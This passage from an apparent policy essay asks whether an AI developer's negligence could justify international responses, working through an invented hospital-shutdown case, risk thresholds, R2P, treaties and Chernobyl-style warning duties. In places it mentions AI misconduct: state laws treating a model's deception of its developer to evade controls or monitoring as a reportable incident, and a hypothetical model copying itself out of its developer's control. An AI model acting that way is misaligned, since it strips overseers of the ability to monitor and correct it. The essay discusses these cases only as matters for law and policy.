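The details of these definitions could change the outcome of a case. A system that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's figure but not the model bill's. Ten separate failures in a year, each killing twelve people, would meet only the model bill's figure, because its definition counts all 120 deaths together and California's counts each incident separately.

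The figures are also political choices. The California State Assembly considered an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people. Researchers sometimes use "catastrophic" for much larger disasters, and Chin's example is several million deaths.

The invented disaster, with 3,000 deaths, is far above all of these thresholds except Chin's. Whether California's law would have classed it as a catastrophic risk depends on its cause. A system that broke into hospital networks on its own would probably have carried out a cyberattack, but a shutdown caused by a faulty update might not fit any of the three kinds of incident. The law also gives no figure for how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

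Legislators wrote these definitions to set companies' duties under domestic law, not to decide what one country may do to another. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. It also requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report and can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The model bill makes developers pay damages without proof of fault.

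California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured is reasonable for requiring a company to file a report, but it would be very low for imposing sanctions on the company's government. A coach crash can harm that many people. Anyone who proposed the same threshold for intervention would need to justify it for that purpose, which California's legislators did not have to do.

Domestic reports would not necessarily reach the affected state either. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and allows officials to share them with other parts of the state and federal governments, but does not mention foreign governments. The published summaries of risk assessments are more useful to foreigners, although a developer may black out trade secrets. If the invented home state had enforced a similar law, the affected state might have first learned of the 1-in-200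 result from such a summary.

### A small chance of a disaster

The International Law Commission explained in its commentary on the prevention articles that the threshold depends on the combined effect of the probability and magnitude of harm. Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant transboundary harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A very low probability of merely significant harm falls below the threshold. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. The Commission gave no numbers, but a 1-in-200 annual chance of killing 3,000 people seems to be the kind of risk it had in mind.

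The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. Under this standard, a developer could not plead ignorance because it never ran the relevant test. A safe activity can also become risky, for example if an earthquake weakens a reservoir or new research reveals a flaw in a structure. A new test could likewise reveal a dangerous fault in an AI system that hospitals have used for years.

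A risk that meets this threshold has fairly modest legal consequences. The home state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. The states at risk have a say in how to manage it, but not a veto. If the home state neglects its duty, it may be responsible for that failure, but the activity itself does not become unlawful. The articles are limited to physical consequences, so the rule applies to AI only by analogy.

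The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), formerly the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

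The idea has lasted, though. In August 2025 the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), a learned society, adopted a resolution with almost the same definition of risk, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). The resolution adds long-term impacts, but it covers only the environment of places such as the high seas and the deep seabed, so hospitals are well outside its scope.

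The resolution is still a helpful model because it attaches different duties to different levels of evidence. If there are "plausible indications" that a proposed activity may cause harm, the state must make sure someone assesses the risk. If the assessment finds a risk, the state must notify other states and share information. A possible risk of serious or irreversible harm also calls for precautionary measures.

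One way to combine probability and magnitude is to multiply them. In the invented case, the expected number of deaths is 0.005 × 3,000, or 15 a year. This is an average over many years or many similar systems. In any single year, the system either fails and kills 3,000 people or kills nobody.

An expected-value test limits that average, while a worst-case test limits only the size of the largest possible disaster. The table compares the invented system with two others that also threaten people abroad. It uses arbitrary limits of 12 expected deaths a year and 1,000 deaths in the worst case.

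| System | Annual chance of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Above the expected-value limit? | Above the worst-case limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatcher that makes frequent small errors | Practically certain | 15 | 15 | Yes | No |
| Invented case | 1 in 200 | 3,000 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant that could help start a pandemic | 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 10 | No | Yes |

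The dispatcher and the invented system score the same on the expected-value test, even though people can notice and correct a dispatcher's errors after the first few deaths, while 3,000 deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and leave no time to learn. The test is also unreliable for very small probabilities, which nobody can measure well. If the chance of the pandemic were really 1 in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 100 a year, and the research assistant would go from the least worrying of the three systems to the most.

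A worst-case test avoids that problem by ignoring probability, but it creates a bigger one. Outsiders could use it to justify acting against nearly any powerful AI system, because almost anyone can describe a route from such a system to a huge disaster. A workable threshold probably needs a minimum probability as well as a minimum severity, although the International Law Commission did not set a minimum probability for disastrous harm. Shue's requirement of a known mechanism would also exclude the most speculative cases.

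### Waiting for the harm or acting on the risk

A trigger can require that the harm has already happened, as the model bill's does, or only that there is a risk of it. Waiting for the harm provides better evidence, and it works fairly well when harm builds gradually, because the first deaths can justify action that prevents the rest. In the invented case, the first failure kills 3,000 people, so a response that waited for it would come too late to save them.

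Letting states respond to a risk before the harm occurs could save lives, but it also makes mistakes and abuse more likely, because a government with a rival AI industry can exaggerate a probability more easily than a death toll. The developer's own government has a reason to play the risk down. In 2001, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty tried to limit abuse by proposing that states have clear evidence before taking early military action.

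Governments could also use a smaller incident as a trigger. California and New York treat some deception by a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary that first appeared on the Forbes website, suggests a standard international definition that would also include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and failed biological safeguards. Companies would have about 72 hours to report an incident.

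An incident of this kind is harder to exaggerate than a probability and may come early enough for mass deaths to be prevented. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were such a warning. But some disasters happen without a smaller incident first. In the invented case, the only warning was a test result, which would probably not count as an incident under either state's law.

### Compute and capability thresholds

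Another early signal is compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. California and New York apply their laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, and the companies that rent out the computers can partly check it. California's law covers a developer once it starts a training run of that size, before anyone can test the finished model.

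*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes a narrow binding agreement on loss of human control and on the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The agreement would apply only to models that exceed a compute threshold, set somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, and have also shown capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and keep full discretion over the rest.

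His model is the regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. They identified these banks by size and by judgements about factors such as how easily other banks could replace them. For AI, compute would replace size, and demonstrated capability would replace those judgements.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary describes governments as converging on the same range of computation. South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, along with capability and social impact. A Chinese framework has a special tier near that figure, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar figure.

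This agreement is limited. The American bill is only a discussion draft, and the EU presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Stauffacher and the commentary both draw on a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, so they are not independent evidence of a consensus. Their lists of extreme risks also differ, since only the commentary includes mass persuasion and only Stauffacher includes military misuse.

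Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Stauffacher concedes that a fixed number becomes less informative as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, so an equally capable model would fall far below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and state officials must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Stauffacher would have the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review an international threshold.

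Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they come later and testers need access to the model. The phrase "well beyond the prior state of the art" is also a problem because the standard rises as models improve. The first model able to attack a power grid would meet it. Once several competitors' models could do the same, a new model with that ability would no longer meet it, although it would be no safer.

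Neither compute nor capability would show that a developer had left out a safeguard. The invented system could be a fairly small model with access to hospital controls, in which case a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. An international body could use the two measures to choose which developers to watch most closely, but it would need other evidence of an omission. The Strategic Foresight Group wants the compute band to apply only to its list of extreme risks, so that it is not used to justify sweeping global regulation.

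### False alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when real dangers are rare. Suppose an international panel screens 1,000 AI systems, 10 of which would cause a disaster if left alone. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The panel would flag 9 dangerous systems and about 50 of the 990 safe ones, so 9 of the 59 alarms, or roughly 15%, would be correct. If one of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, less than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

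A second test of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. About 8 of the 9 dangerous systems would fail again, but only 2 or 3 of the 50 safe ones would, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be right. However, the panel would miss about two dangerous systems instead of one. Independence is also hard to achieve, because two teams that rely on the same developer's logs will tend to make the same mistakes.

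The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. If developers installed a $40 million safeguard after each of the 59 alarms, they would spend about $2.4 billion in total. Preventing nine disasters on the scale of the invented case would avoid $108 billion in damage and save 27,000 lives, so the panel's warnings would be well worth having even though most were wrong. But if every alarm led to sanctions, outsiders would punish governments over about 50 safe systems, and those governments would have good reason to stop sharing test results.

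The threshold should therefore vary with the kind of response. A 15% chance that a warning is right is ample reason to ask a developer for its test results but a poor reason to coerce its government. In the invented case, the warning deserves more trust than a typical alarm from the panel because it came from the developer's own test. A company may hide evidence against its own product but has little reason to make it up, so the affected state could rely on the 1-in-200 figure more than on a similar estimate from a rival government's laboratory.

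## Sovereignty and whether to widen the grounds for intervention

Governments adopted the responsibility to protect (R2P) for cases where a state fails the people inside its own borders. An AI developer's failure may kill mainly people in other countries, which would weaken the home state's claim that its conduct is an internal matter.

### When the harm crosses a border

The affected state is also sovereign, and its authority over its own territory includes running hospitals there. Since both governments can appeal to sovereignty, the home state's appeal to it does not settle the argument.

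In 1986 the International Court of Justice protected the choices that a state may make freely from outside intervention. The number of safety inspectors a ministry employs is normally such a choice. That is harder to argue when the choice exposes foreign hospitals to a 1-in-200 annual chance of a shutdown, because the people at risk have no vote in that state.

This argument has limits. Before the system fails, the affected state faces a risk but has not yet suffered an injury, and almost every state imposes some risk on its neighbours. Even an injury would entitle it to complain but not to enter the other state's territory. In Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines, even though mines there had damaged British warships. The affected state may also be able to partly protect itself by ordering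 its hospitals to disconnect, if they chose to connect to the system. Its complaint is much stronger if the system can reach them without their consent, because it may then have no such option.

### When all the victims are at home

Suppose instead that the system could disable only the home state's hospitals, and that the 3,000 dead were that state's citizens. The case now fits R2P's structure, because a government is failing its own population. But nobody has committed any of the four crimes, and no other state has suffered an injury.

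Human rights law covers this situation better. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, write that a state can sometimes breach international law by failing to protect civilians from non-state killers, a category they think would probably include AI systems. They cite Osman v. United Kingdom, a 1998 case in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy's father dead. The European Court of Human Rights said that the police must act on a real and immediate risk to an identified person, but found no breach because the family had not shown that the police knew or should have known of one. A small annual risk to unnamed patients fits that test poorly, though the rubbish-tip case shows that judges will also protect a whole neighbourhood.

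According to Druzin and colleagues, the state still has a duty after a disaster to provide a remedy for the victims and to investigate and prosecute the people responsible for the system. Developers sometimes say that the system was so complex that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Druzin and colleagues reply that people who go ahead with a design despite a grave risk should bear more responsibility.

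A state can sometimes enforce a duty owed to another country's citizens. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia, which had suffered no special injury, continue a genocide case against Myanmar. Coercion is harder to defend than litigation, because the victims may be able to sue the developer or vote their government out themselves. They may also have knowingly accepted the risk in return for cheaper medical care, and foreigners are badly placed to overrule that choice. But people cannot knowingly accept a risk that the developer hid from them, and they cannot vote a government out in sham elections.

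### The case for wider grounds

People who favour wider grounds for intervention base their argument on the harm to victims. A patient whose ventilator stops will die whether a hacker, a general or a developer who postponed a safeguard caused the power cut. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty reasoned similarly in 2001. Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, praised the responsibility to protect (R2P) in a 2008 article for adopting the victims' point of view.

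Neglect can also be easier to prevent than an attack. The home state in the invented case only has to enforce a law it already has, whereas Serbia would have had to restrain a foreign army. It would be odd to excuse a state's failure to act when states are expected to act in cases where prevention is harder.

Some harms, such as the patients' deaths, also cannot be undone. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not make the early evidence any better.

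An argument that starts from the victims is too broad, because it covers far more than AI. *A Southern Conception of "Sovereignty as Responsibility"* (Quinton-Brown, 2022) cites a 2005 speech to the UN General Assembly by Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi. Abdullah said that eight million people a year were dying because they were too poor to stay alive, and that allowing this to continue was "equally a crime against humanity". Few supporters of R2P would agree that giving too little aid is a ground for intervention.

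Anyone who wants to add AI developers' omissions to the grounds for intervention therefore needs a reason to single them out. The best reason is probably that the danger comes from a company under the home state's control. Asking a state to stop a harm that begins on its own territory demands less of it than asking it to rescue strangers from a harm it had no part in.

### Responsibility to humanity

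In *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2018) proposes a duty to outsiders that could support this request. He finds R2P too narrow because it covers only the four crimes and deals mainly with conflicts inside states, and he thinks it has drawn attention to military force and away from milder remedies. He would add a "responsibility to humanity", under which governments consider outsiders' interests in all their affairs and cooperate against threats that no state can manage alone.

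Luban builds on the work of the lawyer Eyal Benvenisti, who compares today's states to two hundred families in one crowded apartment building. The families cannot ignore each other as owners of separate country estates mostly could, and Luban thinks they share responsibility for the building as well as for their own flats.

Luban worries that hacking attacks on hospitals and power grids could cause mass casualties. He was writing about attackers, so his argument covers a negligent developer only by extension. But he also fears that a state will mistake private hackers for a hostile government in disguise. A state could easily make the same mistake about an AI system that accidentally shut down its hospitals.

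The usual response to a state that ignored this responsibility would be legal and political, not military. Luban hopes the responsibility will gradually become law, but he does not claim that it already is. He gives the example of the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that requires its members to give information to citizens of other member states. A similar rule for AI would let doctors in the affected state ask for the 1-in-200 result.

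It is less clear how much a state must give up for foreigners. Benvenisti limits the duty to cases where helping outsiders requires no sacrifice from a state's own people. The home state could perhaps avoid the duty by arguing that the safeguard would raise prices or eliminate jobs for its citizens. Luban accepts some short-term sacrifice because he thinks every people benefits in the medium term if states control shared threats together. His argument is persuasive for a country exposed to other countries' AI systems, but a country that hosts most of the dangerous developers would give up more than it received, at least at first. Luban concedes that states have an incentive to free-ride and that overcoming it will take "great ingenuity in institutional design".

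### What the ecological debate adds

Environmental scholars have already debated whether states may use force against a danger that starts in one country and spreads to others. In *Ecological Intervention*, Eckersley (2007) thought the case was strongest for multilateral action in an environmental emergency with major effects across borders, and she was willing to call such action ecological self-defence. If a government destroyed nature and violated human rights inside its own territory, she thought the case for intervention was as precarious as the case for humanitarian intervention. She considered military rescue of other species the hardest to justify.

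Her example of a cross-border emergency was a reactor about to melt down, as at Chernobyl. In the invented case, as with the reactor, the danger has a single source, the operator could remove it, and many of the possible victims live abroad. Climate change, by contrast, has countless sources. Humphrey (2007), in *On Not Being Green about Ecological Intervention*, asked how anyone could weigh an endangered species against the people who would die in a war to save it. The AI case avoids this problem because there are human lives on both sides of the comparison.

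Self-defence fits AI much less well. In *Some Worries about Ecological-Humanitarian Intervention and Ecological Defense*, Woods (2007) relied on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a state may strike first only if the enemy clearly intends harm and is preparing to do it, and waiting would make the danger worse. Polluters rarely intend to hurt anyone, so Woods thought an attack on them would resemble the preventive war against Iraq in 2003. He wanted to leave harmful pollution to the police and the courts. His objection is even stronger against a developer with a 1-in-200 annual risk, because that danger is harder to observe than an overheating reactor.

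Humphrey had doubts about intervening even in the case of the reactor, because a war with a heavily armed state could do more harm than the radiation. He cited a study that found no rise in cancer rates across Europe clearly attributable to Chernobyl, apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions. He accepted that force might sometimes make sense in a catastrophic emergency, but he did not want to give states a standing right to use it.

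Governments may demand such a right anyway. Martin (2020), in *Climate Wars and Jus ad Bellum*, expects states to treat "climate rogue states" as threats to their security and to press for changes to the rules on the use of force. In *Geoengineering and the Use of Force* (2021), he describes the likely targets as states that others believe are "recklessly and unlawfully" contributing to the danger. An affected state could make almost the same accusation about AI.

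Martin's later work concerns geoengineering, which is closer to AI in that a single actor could affect the whole world. In *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, Martin and Moore (2025) write that many states, and even some non-state actors, could afford to spray cooling particles into the stratosphere. They find virtually no global institutions to regulate such spraying.

### Pretexts and the experience of weaker states

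Each new ground for intervention gives governments another excuse to pursue their own interests. Humphrey quotes the British Foreign Office on a right of humanitarian intervention: "the scope for abusing such a right argues strongly against its creation." AI would offer good pretexts, since a government that demands a foreign developer's test results may also want the developer's trade secrets.

Humphrey reports that the legal scholar Ryan Goodman, by contrast, thinks leaders who justify an operation on humanitarian grounds find it hard to abandon that justification later, which makes a full-scale war less likely. The same could hold for AI if the demand is specific. A government that asked only for the missing safeguard would have no complaint left once the developer installed it, but it could keep finding faults if it demanded proof of complete safety.

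Many Asian, African and Latin American governments judge proposals for intervention by their experience of empire and, more recently, of Libya. Quinton-Brown argues that these governments treat sovereignty as qualified, though Western critics often caricature them as believing it is absolute. They accept that no government has a right to massacre its people and that the Security Council may authorise force to save lives, but they reject the idea that a failing state loses its authority to outsiders. The 2001 commission came close to that idea when it wrote that intervention suspends claims to sovereignty where the intervener needs authority over a territory to restore peace and good government.

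These governments also deny that sovereignty was the main obstacle to rescuing people in the past. In April 1994, early in the Rwandan genocide, Nigeria proposed a resolution to give the UN force in Rwanda more troops and the power to protect civilians. It did so on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. Quinton-Brown concludes that the world needed the will to honour its existing commitments, not a new theory of sovereignty.

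In an AI case, his distinction would let outsiders insist on a safeguard but not take over the home state's regulator. Governments in the global South may also have more to gain here than in the debate over atrocities. Few host leading developers, so most would be affected states. But they would often need a stronger country's support to press a complaint, and would then have to trust that country's motives.

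### A duty that belongs to nobody in particular

In *Dangerous duties*, Cunliffe (2010) argues that the responsibility to protect (R2P) makes powerful states less accountable. He was responding to Arbour, who wanted to replace the right to intervene with a duty. She reasoned that states can use a right whenever it suits their interests, but a duty would require them to explain why they failed to act.

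Cunliffe replies that nobody in particular has this duty. Everyone knows whom to blame if a lifeguard ignores a drowning swimmer, but if everyone on the beach shares a vague duty to help, each person can leave it to someone else. Cunliffe calls this an imperfect duty and argues that powerful states will decide when to carry it out. These states will also find intervention easier to defend, because they can claim to act for humanity and not just for themselves. The target state, meanwhile, must justify its freedom from interference, which Cunliffe compares to losing the presumption of innocence.

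He is also worried about democracy. A government should answer to its own people. If it must answer to foreigners for how it treats those people, he thinks it becomes responsible *for* them rather than *to* them, more like a guardian than a representative.

Arbour tried to make the duty more definite. She drew on the Bosnian genocide judgment, which tied a state's duty to its influence over the killers, to argue that neighbours and states with global reach should do more. She also suggested that a failure to act might itself be a legal wrong. Cunliffe answers that heavier duties for strong states amount to a licence to police weak ones. The philosopher Kok-chor Tan pointed out that the duty lacks a capable agent assigned to carry it out, and Cunliffe says no version of R2P has named one.

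Luban replies to the related charge of colonialism. Colonial powers claimed to be trustees for the peoples they ruled, but under his proposal every state is both a trustee and a beneficiary, so none is subject to another. This is a fair answer in principle, but it does not explain how a small state would make a large one do its share.

Cunliffe's objections are somewhat weaker when harm crosses a border. The home state has an obvious duty to control its developer, and the affected state is the obvious one to demand that it do so. Foreign pressure also would not come between the home state and the people it endangers, because that state never represented them. But the gap Cunliffe describes reappears if the affected state is too weak to press its complaint, since no other state has a clear duty to do so on its behalf.

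### Powerful home states

Humanitarian intervention has usually meant strong states acting in weak ones, but the greatest dangers from AI may come from strong states. Alexander and Simon note that many of the leading laboratories are incorporated in the United States, and most of the others are in China. Both countries can veto Security Council action, so wider grounds for intervention might apply in practice only to smaller countries, perhaps when a company there had adapted an American or Chinese model, and not to the makers of the most capable systems.

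Humphrey saw the same problem in climate change. If pollution across borders justifies ecological intervention, Bangladesh and the Maldives have a case against the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan, whose emissions contribute to the rising seas that threaten both countries. Neither could fight those powers directly, so Humphrey asked whether they could use proxies to attack power stations. He called this fanciful, but he wanted supporters of intervention to consider what their principle implied.

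A rule that powerful states can escape may still have some value. A small country could cite it in negotiations, and a great power that had used it against others would find it awkward to ignore. But the rule could make things worse by giving the governments of the leading developers a respectable reason to shut down foreign competitors.

Powerful states may also act without any agreed rule. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would be responding to a bid for dominance rather than to negligence, and a great power would have little reason to take such a risk to protect a small country's hospitals.

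### Three designs compared

Governments could add negligence to R2P, negotiate a separate AI treaty, or leave the grounds for intervention as they are.

| Design | Victims abroad | Victims at home | A home state that objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended R2P | Covered only if the duty extends beyond a state's own populations | Covered | Under political pressure but no new legal duty |
| AI treaty with advance consent | Covered | Covered if the members agree | Not bound unless it joins |
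| No new trigger | Existing duties to prevent harm abroad may apply | Human rights law applies | Bound by existing duties, though their application to AI is uncertain |

To amend R2P, governments would have to change both its list of crimes and its reference to each state's own populations. They seem unlikely to agree, even apart from the fear of diluting the doctrine. In 2021 the General Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to make R2P an annual agenda item. But Quinton-Brown finds that at least a dozen members of the Non-Aligned Movement and the G77 regard R2P's meaning as unclear or disputed. These states would probably want to settle the existing text before extending it.

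A separate treaty would respect sovereignty by having each state consent, before any emergency, to share test results, admit inspectors and accept certain consequences if it ignored a warning. An inspection would then not be intervention, even if the government of the day disliked it. The African Union's members gave similar consent in 2000, when they accepted that the Union could intervene over grave crimes. In the Wimbledon case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that the right to make international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. Luban thinks members of the United Nations have given up more than that, because they promised to carry out Security Council decisions they could not foresee. A treaty with a fixed list of measures would commit them to less.

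The treaty could also assign the duty to a particular body, as Tan requires. Chesterman (2021) considers the authority and structure of an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, and the bargain that would support it. The bargain is likely to be the hardest part. The United States and China would have to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable companies, and without those two countries the treaty would not cover most of the leading developers. Members could penalize countries that stay out, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer did by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls.

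A member might also leave an AI treaty just when a warning arrived. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI treaty could require longer notice and keep a state's duties in force for any risk reported before it left.

States already have some ways to respond without a new trigger for intervention, which strengthens the case against adding one. The affected state could rely on the no-harm rule and other existing duties, if they cover AI. The Security Council can already respond to threats to peace that have nothing to do with the four crimes. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered all states to adopt a detailed list of measures against terrorism. If states decide each case separately, as Humphrey preferred, anyone who wants to use force still has to justify it. But a developer then cannot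 tell in advance which omissions will provoke a response, so it has less reason to pay for a safeguard. A small affected state would also have to find supporters for each case.

A treaty is the best of these designs for cross-border harm if the main home states join it, because they would have consented to its measures and a named agency would be responsible for carrying them out. If those states do not join, a treaty would do little for the affected state in the invented case. The affected state would still have to ask for the test result under rules that may not entitle it to an answer.

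## Responses without coercion: warning, inquiry, assistance and compensation

An affected state can ask for information, seek help, propose an inquiry or claim compensation without intervening in the affairs of the developer's home state. Governments have agreed on rules for these responses when the harm involves reactors, diseases or satellites, but not when it involves AI systems. The affected state in the hypothetical case could use those rules as models for a new agreement but could not rely on them in a claim.

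| Response | Who starts it | Whose consent it needs | What the affected state gains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The developer or the home state | Nobody's | Time to protect itself | The source does not know of the danger, or hides it |
| Inquiry | The affected state or an international body | The home state's, for access to staff and records | An account of the facts that both sides may accept | The home state refuses access |
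| Assistance | The state that needs help, or one that offers it | Both the helper's and the recipient's | Engineers, equipment and technical details | Help comes too late, or only the developer knows the remedy |
| Compensation | The affected state or the victims | Usually the home state's, for a settlement or a court case between states | Money or an acknowledgement | It comes after the deaths, and causation may be hard to prove |

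### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned no other country. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials ruled out a leak at Forsmark and concluded from the wind that the material came from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident, then announced one that evening in a few sentences. By then, governments downwind had lost more than two and a half days in which they could have told farmers to keep cows off contaminated grass.

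Within five months, governments negotiated two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and adopted both on 26 September 1986. The first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, requires a state to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, any country that a radioactive release may physically affect. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and pass on whatever information would help others to limit the consequences. If an affected state asks for more, the notifying state must answer promptly. The duty covers reactors run by private companies under the state's jurisdiction, so a government cannot leave the warning to the operator.

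This duty applies only once an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to. A test showing that a working reactor had a 1-in-200 chance of failing each year would not trigger it. A treaty that copied this wording for AI would help the hospitals only once the system was failing or about to fail, when they might have minutes to disconnect. To help them in the years before that, the treaty would also have to require states to report bad test results.

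A state can also say nothing. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to harm anyone. No government reported an accident. Scientists traced the material to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. Other governments knew that something had happened because the material drifted over their detectors, but they would have no similar way to detect a bad test result on an AI developer's server.

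### Asking for help

The other 1986 treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, lets a state ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it may refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory. Brazil requested help under the treaty in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died. Foreign specialists came to advise on treatment and decontamination.

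In the invented case, a similar treaty would let the affected state ask a neighbour for generators and the home state for engineers. Like the draft articles on disasters, it would not guarantee that either sent them. The affected state would also have to repay a helper's costs unless the helper waived them, so it might have to pay the government whose neglect had contributed to the disaster. The 1986 treaty reduces this risk slightly by requiring a helper to consider where the accident originated when deciding whether to charge.

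The most useful help after an AI failure may be information, such as how to shut the system down without damaging the equipment it controls. The developer may be the only one with that information, and its staff may never have spoken to the people who run affected services such as hospitals. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that leading developers have planned far more carefully for preventing failures than for working with others after one. It argues that they underinvest in this planning because the benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever pays for standby staff or delays a launch.

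Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for each crisis, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. Some participants might post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had named occurred.

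If the invented developer had filed a plan promising to install a safeguard whenever a test showed an annual risk above 1 in 1,000, the 1-in-200 result would have met that trigger. The developer would then have lost its bond by postponing the safeguard, without any need to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. The authority would still have needed to learn of the test result, and the bond would have had to be large enough to matter compared with the $40 million cost. The affected state would also have needed access to the plan. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the filings to relevant actors, and a foreign health ministry might not qualify under a purely national registry.

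Mengesha expects developers to resist publishing their triggers, since vagueness gives them more room in dealings with regulators and competitors. AI failures are also harder to classify than nuclear accidents. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear events, so a foreign official who hears a rating knows roughly how bad the accident is. He gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Officials in two countries could easily disagree about how alarming that was.

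### Following up an unofficial report

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, go further than the nuclear treaties in dealing with a silent government. A state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international public health emergency. But WHO can also act on a news report, a doctor's message or information from another government. It must then ask the state to verify the report, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO may keep its informant's name confidential for good reason. If the state rejects an offer to work together and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

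WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The procedure gave WHO no right to send investigators to Wuhan without China's agreement.

An AI agency with similar powers could help most when the developer's staff know more than the regulator. An engineer could report the 1-in-200 result to the agency, which would ask the home state to verify it. After that request, the regulator could no longer claim that it had never heard of the test. If the home state still did nothing, the affected state would find it much easier to prove that the government knew of the danger.

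Reporting to an AI agency would work only if the agency could tell a serious report from a malicious or mistaken one. Health officials can ask for laboratory samples and have another laboratory test them. An AI agency would need access to the model or to detailed logs, which the developer would want to protect. A rival company could also send false reports to make a competitor spend time answering them.

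Governments have sometimes set up an inquiry after an accident that one of them suspected was deliberate. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. At least two fishermen died, and Britain and Russia came close to war. They agreed instead to an inquiry by five admirals from different countries. In February 1905 the admirals reported that the Russians had no justification for opening fire, and Russia paid £65,000 in compensation.

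A similar inquiry could be valuable if an AI system shut down another country's hospitals and that country suspected an attack. Both governments would have to want one, as Britain and Russia did. The admirals could question sailors about what they had seen, but a modern panel would need records that the developer could delete within hours. The affected country's most urgent request would therefore be for the home state to order the developer to preserve its logs.

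### The satellite that fell on Canada

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was coming down. Nobody was hurt, but Canadian and American teams spent months looking for the debris. Canada put its total costs at nearly C$14 million.

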